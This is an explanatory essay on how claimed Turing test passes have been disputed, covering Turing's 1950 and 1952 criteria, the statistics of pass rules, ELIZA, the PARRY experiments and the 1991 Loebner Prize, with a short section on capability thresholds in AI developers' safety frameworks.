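# How declared AI milestones are contested, redefined and forgotten: passed Turing tests and what they imply for safety thresholds

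## What Turing proposed and what would count as passing

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with hidden partners and must say which is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called it the imitation game and offered it in place of the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

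Since the 1960s people have repeatedly announced that a program had passed the Turing test. Each time researchers objected, usually to how the organisers had set up the test or counted the verdicts, and some years later another team announced a first pass. AI developers have now promised new safeguards for when their models reach certain levels of ability, and people can dispute whether a model has reached a level as easily as whether a program has passed the test. Much of the dispute over the Turing test goes back to Turing's own paper, in which he gives a standard and, some pages later, a forecast, without spelling out a procedure for either.

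### The imitation game

Turing first describes the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and a judge (Turing's word is "interrogator") sits in another. The judge knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. They answer by teleprinter so that the judge can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the judge, so if asked about his hair, he may describe long strands in a fashionable cut. The woman tries to help the judge. She can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

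Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the judge will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. He keeps the exchange to text to separate intellectual from physical capacities, and he sees little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

The judge may raise any topic. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness answers the sum after about thirty seconds with 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but it is presumably deliberate, since the judge could identify a machine that did arithmetic instantly and perfectly. A restricted test, which limits the topics or the kinds of question, leaves out much of what he thought made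 the game demanding.

Turing is less consistent about who plays the other part. At first it seems to be a woman, and later in the paper it is a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in Turing's paper, which are man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some scholars have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper (2004), thinks this unlikely, because Turing later described the test as a machine pretending to be a man. Most later organisers have set a machine against a person of either sex, whom Copeland calls the human foil, with both presenting themselves as human.

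Turing also conceded that the game is unfair to machines. A machine might do something that should be called thinking, but so differently from a person that any judge would spot it. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it would not apply to a machine that did play well. Failing the test therefore proves little, and the whole argument depends on what would count as passing.

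### The standard and the forecast

Turing's standard compares two error rates. Organisers would count how often judges go wrong when a man imitates a woman, then how often they go wrong when a machine imitates a person. The machine does well if the second rate is at least as high as the first. Copeland reads the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) follows that reading. The standard sets no fixed percentage, so if men fool the judges in 40% of games, the machine must fool them in at least 40%.

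Most later researchers drop the man-and-woman game and set the threshold at 50%, reasoning that a judge who cannot tell the partners apart can only guess. Jones and Bergen (2025) describe the logic of the test as "one of indistinguishability" in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The 50% threshold differs from Turing's original comparison but serves the same purpose.

The forecast comes several pages later, at the start of a section in which Turing answers objections. He believes that in about fifty years computers will play so well that an average judge "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. The rule that a machine passes by fooling 30% of judges comes solely from that subtraction. This rule was the basis for the 2014 announcement that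 a program called Eugene Goostman had passed.

There are good reasons to read the sentence as only a prediction. Turing introduces it as one of his own beliefs. It also includes a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> (a billion bits, or some 125 megabytes), which nobody treats as a condition of passing. And a judge who is right seven times in ten can still tell the machine from the person, if imperfectly. Machines could therefore have met Turing's forecast for about 2000 and still fallen short of his standard. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier paper from Jones and Bergen's series of experiments, calls the 30% benchmark arbitrary and doubts that Turing meant it as a definition of success.

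There is some basis in the paper for treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Near the end, he writes that the only satisfactory support for his view will come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", and he then asks what steps would make that experiment "successful". So he linked the forecast to success at least once. An organiser who ran the five-minute game and found judges wrong 30% of the time would have confirmed that forecast. It would still be odd to call the result a passed test without addressing Turing's own question, which was whether judges go wrong as often as they do with the man and the woman.

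Gonçalves would set both readings aside and treat the imitation game as a thought experiment. On this view, the 30% is a rough, round number that conveys a change of culture, to a time when people speak of thinking machines without expecting contradiction. Gonçalves adds that Turing ruled out machines specially prepared for the test, and concludes that nobody has ever run a real Turing test. This account is hard to reconcile fully with Turing's remarks about using several interrogators and compiling statistics, but it does explain why he left so much of the test's design unspecified.

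Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the single judge. The jurors are not experts on machines, they judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden partner really is a man. To pass, the machine must deceive a considerable proportion of the jury, though Turing did not say what proportion.

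In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing also gave a much longer forecast. When Newman asked about a machine standing any chance with "no questions barred", Turing said that was at least 100 years away. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, uses the remark to argue that he never predicted a pass around the year 2000. The two forecasts are consistent if the 1950 one was for a halfway mark and the 1952 one was for the full test. Turing may also have grown more cautious in between, and his offhand radio answer is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

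### What Turing left open

Anyone who wants to run the test has to make decisions that Turing left open, including how many judges to use and how skilled they should be. He wanted them "average" in 1950 and inexpert in 1952, but an average judge today has talked to chatbots for years. The word "average" is also ambiguous. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing wrote of "an average interrogator" in the singular, which suggests an average taken over all the judges together, though it could also mean that each judge should be an ordinary person.

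Turing also set no time limit for passing the test. His figure of five minutes was part of his forecast. Longer conversations give judges more chances to find a weakness, so the choice of length can decide the result.

The versions also differ in the number of parties. In the three-party test of 1950, the judge talks to a machine and a human and picks the human. In the 1952 version, the jury seems to talk to one partner at a time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* treats this as a separate, two-party test, in which the judge decides whether a single partner is human or a machine. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In the two-party test, a judge may call every partner human, or every partner a machine, so guessing need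 not produce a score of 50%.

Turing was also vague about the human foils. He wanted them to help the judge, but he did not say how organisers should choose them or what they should have at stake. A foil who gives short or strange answers gives the machine an advantage. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran practical tests, observed that "many humans would fail a Turing Test", as *Normality and the Turing Test* quotes them. The 2024 GPT-4 paper suggests that humans are likely to fail more often as people come to expect more of AI, because a fluent human then looks more like a machine. If so, an unchanged program could do better in a later year.

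The last question is what score counts as passing. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) notes that Turing gave no concrete rule and calls 30% too low a bar. It asks for 50% in the three-party test and requires that no judge identify the machine in the two-party test. It concedes that these criteria might be too strict, and suggests that deceiving 90% of judges might be enough in a two-party version. These proposals are all reasonable, but they differ widely. Organisers could put such rules in writing before a test begins, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did for a bet, but few have.

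### One set of verdicts under several rules

The result of a Turing test depends heavily on the pass criterion, the rule that turns verdicts into "passed" or "failed". Suppose ten judges each play ten three-party games against the same program. Four of them pick the program as the human in eight of their ten games, and the other six make that mistake once each. That makes 38 wrong verdicts (32 plus 6) in 100 games, so the program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, is 38%.

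| Pass criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges go wrong in at least 30% of games | Pass (38%) |
| Judges go wrong in at least 50% of games | Fail (38%) |
| Judges go wrong as often as in the man-and-woman game | Pass if men fool them in 35 games of 100, fail if in 45 |
| The typical judge is right no more than 70% of the time | Fail (six of the ten are right 90% of the time) |
| At least 30% of judges go wrong more often than not | Pass (four of ten) |

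Two of these rules are different readings of the same sentence by Turing. His forecast has come true if all the games are pooled, since judges are right 62% of the time, but not if judges are considered individually, since most of them are hardly ever wrong.

The number of games also affects whether a program passes. Many researchers ask whether the win rate differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. If the games are independent (a shaky assumption with judges this uneven), 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least as far from half as 38 heads only about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, the judges can tell the difference and the program fails. If the organisers had stopped at 50 games with 19 wrong verdicts, the win rate would still be 38%, but a coin would land that far from half about 12% of the time. The program would then count as indistinguishable from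 a human only because the organisers had collected less evidence.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge this weakness in any rule that rewards a failure to find a difference. Their remedy is to run a much weaker program through the same test. If the judges reliably catch the weak program, the test can detect at least some differences. The problem has arisen with real data. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that some versions of the language model GPT-4 met the 30% mark but none reached 50%, and calls the outcome ambiguous.

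### Objections made before any serious pass

People often accuse critics of raising the bar after a machine has cleared it, so it helps to know which objections were published beforehand. Two are especially useful because they support opposing conclusions.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a machine could pass with no intelligence at all. The number of conversations that can be typed in an hour is enormous but finite, so in principle a team of programmers could list every one in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Its answers would be as good as its programmers could make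 them, but Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'.

Copeland traces the idea of such a look-up machine to the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956, before Block. He replies that it works only against a definition of thinking, which Turing said he was not giving. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner processes. Copeland's answer seems sufficient for practical tests, since no actual computer could store or search a list of the size required.

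Block's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. How easily a program fools them depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and Block thought it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on that.

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, thought the test too hard. French accepted that anything that passed would be intelligent, but held that only something that had lived as people do could pass. In French's parable, the only flying animals on an island are seagulls. The island's philosophers certify something as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar, so helicopters, jets and bats all fail.

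French proposed testing machines with questions that draw on unconscious associations. A judge might ask both partners to rate how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. The judge polls a group of people beforehand and then picks as human whichever partner answers more like the group. French thought no machine without human experience could imitate those ratings. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a simple program with no body could answer such questions.

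If a machine passes, someone who agrees with Block can still deny that it is intelligent without revising their view, but someone who agrees with French has to accept that it is intelligent, give up part of his 1990 argument, or show that the judges asked the wrong questions.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers now set their own milestones and attach consequences to them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires new safeguards or a halt. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as set in advance to show when a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger protection. Sixteen companies promised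 such frameworks when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024). The signatories agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Those thresholds are defined by risk, whereas METR (2025) looks for thresholds for specific capabilities in the published policies. The companies also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, but the Seoul text set no level of ability and no test for measuring one.

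## ELIZA and PARRY, 1966 to 1979

The earliest claims of a passed Turing test concern ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a therapist, and PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. Both programs looked for patterns in the text they received and built their replies from lines their programmers had written in advance. Their roles also made them much easier to mistake for humans.

### How ELIZA works

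Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the program ELIZA in January 1966. *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program reads a separate script, which lists keywords and gives rules for answering sentences that contain them. DOCTOR, the script responsible for most of ELIZA's fame, imitates a therapist of the Carl Rogers school, who mainly reflects patients' remarks back to them.

In the published sample conversation, a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program gets from there to a reply in five steps:

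1. It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords. It treats the comma as a break, and because "Well" is not a keyword, it throws that part away.
2. It swaps the pronouns as it scans, so "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. Here the only one with rules attached is "my", which has rank 2.
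4. It tries the patterns listed under "my" in order. The first needs a family word such as "mother", and "boyfriend" is not on the list. The second accepts anything with "your" in it and splits the text at that word.
5. It fills in the first reply listed for that pattern, which is "your" plus everything that came after it, and prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

When that pattern matches again, the program uses the next reply on the list, so it doesn't immediately repeat itself. If it finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON.

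When "my" is the top-ranked keyword in a sentence, ELIZA also rewrites the sentence a second way and stores the result. Near the end of the conversation, the user types only "Bullies." ELIZA finds no keyword, so it prints the oldest stored line, a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. It would have printed the same line after any other input without a keyword, although the reply reads like a therapist's insight.

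The ranks can also steer a conversation away from awkward questions. "Computer" has rank 50, the highest in the script, so a user who asked whether the therapist was a computer could get the reply DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.

The sample conversation probably makes the program look a little better than it was. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched Weizenbaum's archive and found earlier versions with different wording. They think he probably assembled the published text from several sessions.

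Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. The program therefore needs no information about boats, but it does need a cooperative patient. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) says that he told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role throughout. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse. By Turing's standards, users who stayed in the role were heavily restricting the conversation.

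### "A Turing Test Passed"

At Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company near MIT, Bernie Cosell wrote a copy of ELIZA in Lisp, working from Weizenbaum's article. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Cosell's copy spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and became the version that most AI researchers knew. A Lisp version at BBN also appears in *A Turing Test Passed*, an undated typescript that retells a story from Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist who worked there.

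At about nine one Saturday morning, a BBN vice president came to the computer room hoping to use the machine for a sales demonstration. Someone had left DOCTOR running, with a note on the teletype instructing people to type messages there and end them with a full stop. The vice president knew that Bobrow often worked from a teletype at home, and assumed from the note that this one was connected to it. He typed that he might make some additional sales, and the program printed a question about why he wasn't sure. He typed that this was ridiculous, and it printed another about what he meant. He then typed a telephone number and asked Bobrow to ring it, but he left off the full stop, so the program didn't reply. He rang Bobrow, woke him up and asked, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" Bobrow needed a while to convince him that he had been typing to a computer.

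The typescript calls this "one of the first times a computer has been actually known to pass" Turing's test. It is very weak evidence of that, because it rests on one mistake by one man who did not know there was anything to judge. Because of the note and Bobrow's habits, he thought he already knew who was at the other end. Turing's judge, by contrast, is trying to find the machine and picks questions that might expose it. There was also no human to compare the program with, and nobody gave a verdict.

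The program's replies were bad enough to make the vice president angry, but he still attributed them to a person and thought Bobrow was being rude.

The story also changed as people repeated it. In *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, a post to an online discussion group, Rapp (1990) says the vice president brought a customer with him and shouted at a system administrator the following Monday. Another member of the group replied that this was "not quite what happened". In the typescript, there is no customer and the telephone call comes at once.

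### What Weizenbaum claimed

Weizenbaum connected ELIZA with the Turing test only in passing. He wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He then asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He did not report how many subjects took part or how many were fooled, so his remark gives no win rate and no basis for declaring a pass.

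Weizenbaum spends most of the article trying to make the program look less impressive. He says that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains how it works, and that he wants this to happen to ELIZA. In his view, a listener shows understanding by drawing valid conclusions from what it hears, and keeping a conversation going proves much less. ELIZA discarded nearly everything the user typed, and Weizenbaum admitted that one of its main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He already saw "a certain danger" in the effect on people who had to make decisions from computer output.

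Weizenbaum's best-known story about ELIZA appeared in the 1967 article. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. She knew she was typing to a machine, although people often tell this story alongside claims that ELIZA fooled its users. Her request is evidence that people will confide in a program they know to be a program, but it doesn't show whether they can tell one from a person.

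By 1976 Weizenbaum was alarmed. Berry and Ciston quote his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he writes that a few minutes with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Psychiatrists alarmed him too. He later recalled that many around Cambridge had become "instant converts" and urged him to develop ELIZA for treating patients. He had written in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field and that he did not intend to pursue it. The same article mentions that the psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby did propose to use conversational programs with real patients.

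Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, blames Weizenbaum for changing the test's question. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn to converse, but Weizenbaum wrote the lines himself instead of having the program learn them, and looked at whether people would credit the result with intelligence. Gonçalves adds that Turing had already made Weizenbaum's observation in a 1948 report, where he said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

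ELIZA does not seem to have been the kind of machine Turing hoped for, but the complaint is a little unfair to Weizenbaum. On Shrager's reading, he wanted a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine types, so he was asking his own question about people rather than misreading Turing's. A judge who sees only text also cannot check whether a program learned its replies or had them written for it, so an organiser who wanted to exclude programs like ELIZA would have to do so before the test began.

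### PARRY

Colby, by then at Stanford, was trying to explain paranoia. He and his colleagues thought that a paranoid person searches everything other people say for signs of ill will, and they wrote a program that did the same. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the 1971 version.

The program checks each sentence for patterns that mark it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It classes malevolent sentences as either mental harm ("You are mentally ill", "You belong in a hospital") or physical threats ("Does the Mafia know you are here?"). Offers of help count as benevolent, as do statements that the interviewer believes the patient.

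The program then adjusts three numbers, named fear, anger and mistrust. Mental harm raises anger and a physical threat raises fear. The program calculates mistrust from the other two, so it rises with either. All three fall after a benevolent or neutral sentence. The program picks its reply from one of several lists, depending on the type of sentence, the topics so far and the three numbers. When the interviewer has just insulted it, with anger high and the other two moderate, it uses a list of hostile replies such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

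PARRY had a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the numbers rose faster and the simulated patient had a delusion about the Mafia. The weak version only hinted at suspicion.

When PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one. Such replies would soon seem suspicious from most characters, but psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be guarded, to answer questions with questions and to return to their own fears.

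Psychiatrists' comments while interviewing PARRY, recorded in Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), show this happening. One psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and got the nonsensical reply "Shouldn't I be?" He decided that his question "didn't work too well". When he asked why the patient had mentioned the underworld, PARRY asked what information he had on it, and the psychiatrist called this evasiveness "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. He recognised a later reply about gangsters as a non sequitur, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. By then he was rating the patient's paranoia at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and he kept it there until the end.

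If PARRY had posed as a bus driver, those replies would have looked like faults in a program. A well-chosen character lowers the standard the program has to meet without breaking any of Turing's rules. ELIZA's role as a therapist hid its ignorance in much the same way, though PARRY's role as a patient excused worse replies.

### The tests of 1972

In the first experiment, which Colby published in 1972 with Franklin Hilf, Sylvia Weber and Helena Kraemer, the judges rated paranoia and did not have to find a machine. The team told eight psychiatrists that they would be interviewing hospital patients by teletype. Each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY, and rated how paranoid each reply was. Another 33 psychiatrists, of the 105 the team had written to, rated transcripts. Six of the 41 judges gave PARRY and the patient the same overall score. Of the other 35, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid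 and 20 rated the patient as more paranoid. The 95% confidence interval for PARRY's share, 27% to 59%, includes 50%, which the team took as support for the model.

That split was nearly even because the team had pooled the two versions of PARRY. Judges rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Colby could fairly say that the ratings moved in the direction his theory predicted, but they are weaker evidence that the judges found PARRY and the patients alike.

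The second experiment, which Colby and Hilf reported in December 1972, comes closer to a Turing test. They sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They then sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, since computer scientists might be better at spotting a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Colby and Hilf concluded that neither group could tell the patient from the program.

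The judges in this experiment only read the interviews. Colby and Hilf had not told the psychiatrists who conducted them that one of the patients was a program, because they wanted to avoid "irrelevant questions", which are the questions a judge in Turing's game would want to ask. Some of the interviewers suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages, but nobody had asked them to look for a machine.

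The comparison had other weaknesses. Weber corrected the spelling in what the interviewers typed to PARRY, because the program could fail on a misspelt word. The patients had no such help, though Colby typed for those who could not do it themselves. The comparison also relied on only three patients, one of whom gave six of the interviews.

### What 21 out of 41 can show

A result of 21 out of 41 is 51.2%, which looks like guessing. But a sample this small would often give such a result even if psychiatrists had some real skill. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the observed share and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

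0.512 ± 1.96 × √(0.512 × 0.488 ÷ 41) = 0.512 ± 0.153

So the data are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35.9% to 66.5%. If 33 in every 100 psychiatrists could always spot the program and the rest guessed at random, the group would be right 66.5% of the time (33 plus half of the other 67). The experiment therefore cannot rule out that about a third of psychiatrists could tell PARRY from a patient every time.

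The test was also likely to miss a moderate level of skill. By the usual 5% convention, at least 28 of the 41 judges had to be right to show that the group had beaten chance. A group with a true success rate of 65% would fall short of 28 about six times in ten. The formula also assumes that the judges' errors were independent, which is doubtful because the transcripts came from only eight interviewers and several judges read the same ones. A misleading pair of transcripts would have misled most of the people who read it, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

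The upper limit of 66.5% is below the 70% in Turing's forecast, but the forecast was about judges who ask questions, and these judges did not ask any.

### The dispute over what PARRY had passed

Colby and Hilf kept their claims close to what their data allowed. They wrote that the judges in an ideal test would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves. They said their 1971 model "would not pass such a stringent test because of its linguistic and ...".

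In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published ELIZA, Weizenbaum mocked the idea that a model of a patient is validated when its output matches the patient's. He offered a model of an autistic patient that behaved as such a patient would, by not responding at all. By that standard, a modeller can succeed by choosing a patient who says very little, without explaining anything about the illness.

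Colby's team had already run a serious experiment along similar lines. They built a version of PARRY that printed its usual lines at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team sent the transcripts, paired with patients' interviews, to 200 others. Of the 69 who answered the question about the machine, 34 were right. The random version had done as well as the real one. Colby concluded that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

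Jones and Bergen now run the same kind of check, and recent researchers often use ELIZA as the weak program. In the 1970s the judges did not detect the weak program, which ignored the conversation entirely and got the same score as PARRY. The result of 21 out of 41 is therefore almost no evidence of how good PARRY was.

Colby's remedy was to ask judges about particular features instead of asking which partner was the machine. His team had asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate transcripts on twelve scales. PARRY scored higher than the patients on six scales, including failure to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness, but lower on delusions. So psychiatrists could see clear differences between PARRY and a patient when they rated specific features, even though other psychiatrists reading such transcripts could not tell which was the program.

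Colby also used the ratings to answer critics who attributed PARRY's performance to its prewritten lines. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) he calls this "a weighty criticism", since lines that sound paranoid might be enough on their own. But on the scale for disordered thought, which ran from 0 to 9, the random version averaged 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. The rules for choosing a line evidently brought PARRY closer to the patients. This is a reasonable defence of PARRY as a model, but it doesn't support the claim that PARRY passed a Turing test, which Colby did not press. He wrote that nobody had worked out how to recognise human behaviour over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human". In his view, PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

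In 1979 Jon Heiser, Colby and colleagues published a test in which psychiatrists who knew about the program questioned it themselves. Rapp's post summarises Colby's 1981 account of the test. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by terminal, a few days apart, for 30 to 60 minutes. After every exchange they said whether they thought they were talking to a human or the program, and how sure they were. Five of the ten identified PARRY correctly.

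| Judges | What they did | Right | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Read transcripts of PARRY and a patient | 21 of 41 | 36% to 67% |
| Computer scientists | Read the same transcripts | 32 of 67 | 36% to 60% |
| Psychiatrists | Read transcripts of random PARRY and a patient | 34 of 69 | 37% to 61% |
| Psychiatrists | Interviewed PARRY and a patient | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |

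The last design is much the best of the four, but it has by far the fewest judges. Even if psychiatrists could pick out PARRY three times in four, they would score five or fewer out of ten in about one of every thirteen such experiments. The judges also came to diagnose a patient, and PARRY's character still helped hide the program's mistakes. Rapp quotes a conversation in which someone asks PARRY how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital, and PARRY replies that the time is about eight o'clock. In most conversations that answer would reveal that PARRY was a program, but a psychiatrist might well record it as a symptom.

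## The Loebner Prize, 1991 to 2019

In the 1979 test of PARRY, ten psychiatrists questioned a single program. The Loebner Prize made this kind of test a public contest between several programs, held every year from 1991 to 2019. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize and pledged $100,000 in prize money. The psychologist Robert Epstein set up the contest at the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, which he then ran. Loebner insisted on holding a contest and awarding a prize every year, so the most human-seeming program would win something even if it had not passed a Turing test.

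### The rules of the first contest

Epstein describes the planning in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). A committee that included Weizenbaum, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett as its second chair, spent nearly two years on the rules. The members thought no existing program could cope with open questioning, so they restricted the test and, Epstein writes, "took great pains to protect the computers". Judges had to keep to the one topic posted at each terminal and talk as they would to any other person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no expertise in computer science.

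The committee also dropped Turing's pairing of one machine with one human, because a fair contest would have required an equally convincing human for every program. Instead, each judge would visit every terminal and rank the terminals from least to most human. The program with the highest median rank would win the annual prize. It would also pass the Turing test if its median rank was at least as high as that of a human foil. Each judge would also draw a line across the ranking to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans, which the committee wanted only as a record of the judges' mistakes.

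Epstein put this pass criterion in a memo six months before the contest, so the organisers, unusually, had a written rule in advance. Its weakness was that a program apparently had to match only one of the humans, so a single unconvincing human would have made the test easier for every program.

The committee expected to hold an unrestricted test perhaps every five years. If a program matched a human's median rank in an unrestricted test, it would win the full $100,000 and the contest would end.

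### What the judges decided

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, before an audience of 200. The committee had planned for six programs and four human foils, but some of the rented computers failed and only two of the humans took part. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the reporters' deadlines. Epstein recalls the judges changing terminals about every thirteen minutes. Both could be right if the changeovers were slow, since the time stamps on the published excerpts span an hour and three-quarters.

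The programs' topics included burgundy wine, dry martinis and second-grade schoolwork. Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, and Peter Colby entered a program that talked about problems in romantic relationships. Joseph Weintraub, an independent programmer from New York, chose "whimsical conversation" for his program, PC Therapist. The two humans were Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, and Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare.

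The judges ranked Gozo first overall, Clay second and PC Therapist third. Weintraub therefore won the year's $1,500 prize, but his program had failed by the committee's criterion. It looked much more successful by the lines the judges drew, with five of the ten putting it on the human side. Two did the same for the Colbys' program and one for the schoolchild.

The judges made 8 mistakes in 60 verdicts on programs (13%) and 3 in 20 verdicts on humans (15%). All 3 mistakes about humans were about Clay. At least one judge thought no human could know as much about Shakespeare as Clay did. Clay's replies appeared in blocks instead of letter by letter, which made them look like computer output.

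Shieber points out that some of the mistakes about programs may have followed from the mistakes about Clay. The judges knew that at least two terminals were run by humans, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine could reach the minimum of two humans only by mistaking a program for a human. Epstein replied that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases, though there were only eight mistakes to explain.

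Five out of ten is also the score from the 1979 test of PARRY, and it is just as imprecise. Another reason for caution is that, of the 77 spectators who watched the conversations on large screens and recorded their own verdicts, only five thought PC Therapist was human. Epstein thinks the difference may be because the spectators, unlike the judges, could discuss the conversations with each other.

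### How PC Therapist won

PC Therapist used much the same tricks as ELIZA. One judge typed "I can't say I understand the question" and added a remark about the whimsy of poets. The program replied, "How do you know you can t say you understand the question", and then repeated the remark about poets word for word. It had copied the judge's whole message, changed "I" to "you" and put a stock opening in front. When another judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", the same method produced a reply that ended with "aren't i?"

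The first judge then asked whether the program was repeating things for laughs. It printed an apology for sometimes repeating itself and a joke about not being able to find its electronic organiser. This was probably a stored reply triggered by the word "repeating", but it made an obvious fault look like a person being silly.

PC Therapist owed much of its success to Weintraub's choice of topic, whimsical conversation. Whimsy is a way of talking about anything, so a judge could take any nonsensical reply as whimsical. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after the earlier program whose simulated paranoia excused its strange replies. PC Therapist also imitated the rhythm and corrections of human typing, which no other program did well. Epstein concedes that it may have won "for the wrong reasons".

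At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber told him that this would break the rule against trickery, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rule also barred judges from doing.

### Two opposite conclusions

Newspapers ran headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel" and "Test a breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue him over the claim, and Weintraub apparently withdrew it.

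Zimmer (1992) warned readers of the magazine *Discover* not to conclude from the news reports that computers were close to human intelligence. The article included an interview with PC Therapist to make the point. When the interviewer congratulated the program on its win and asked how it felt, it repeated the congratulations and the question.

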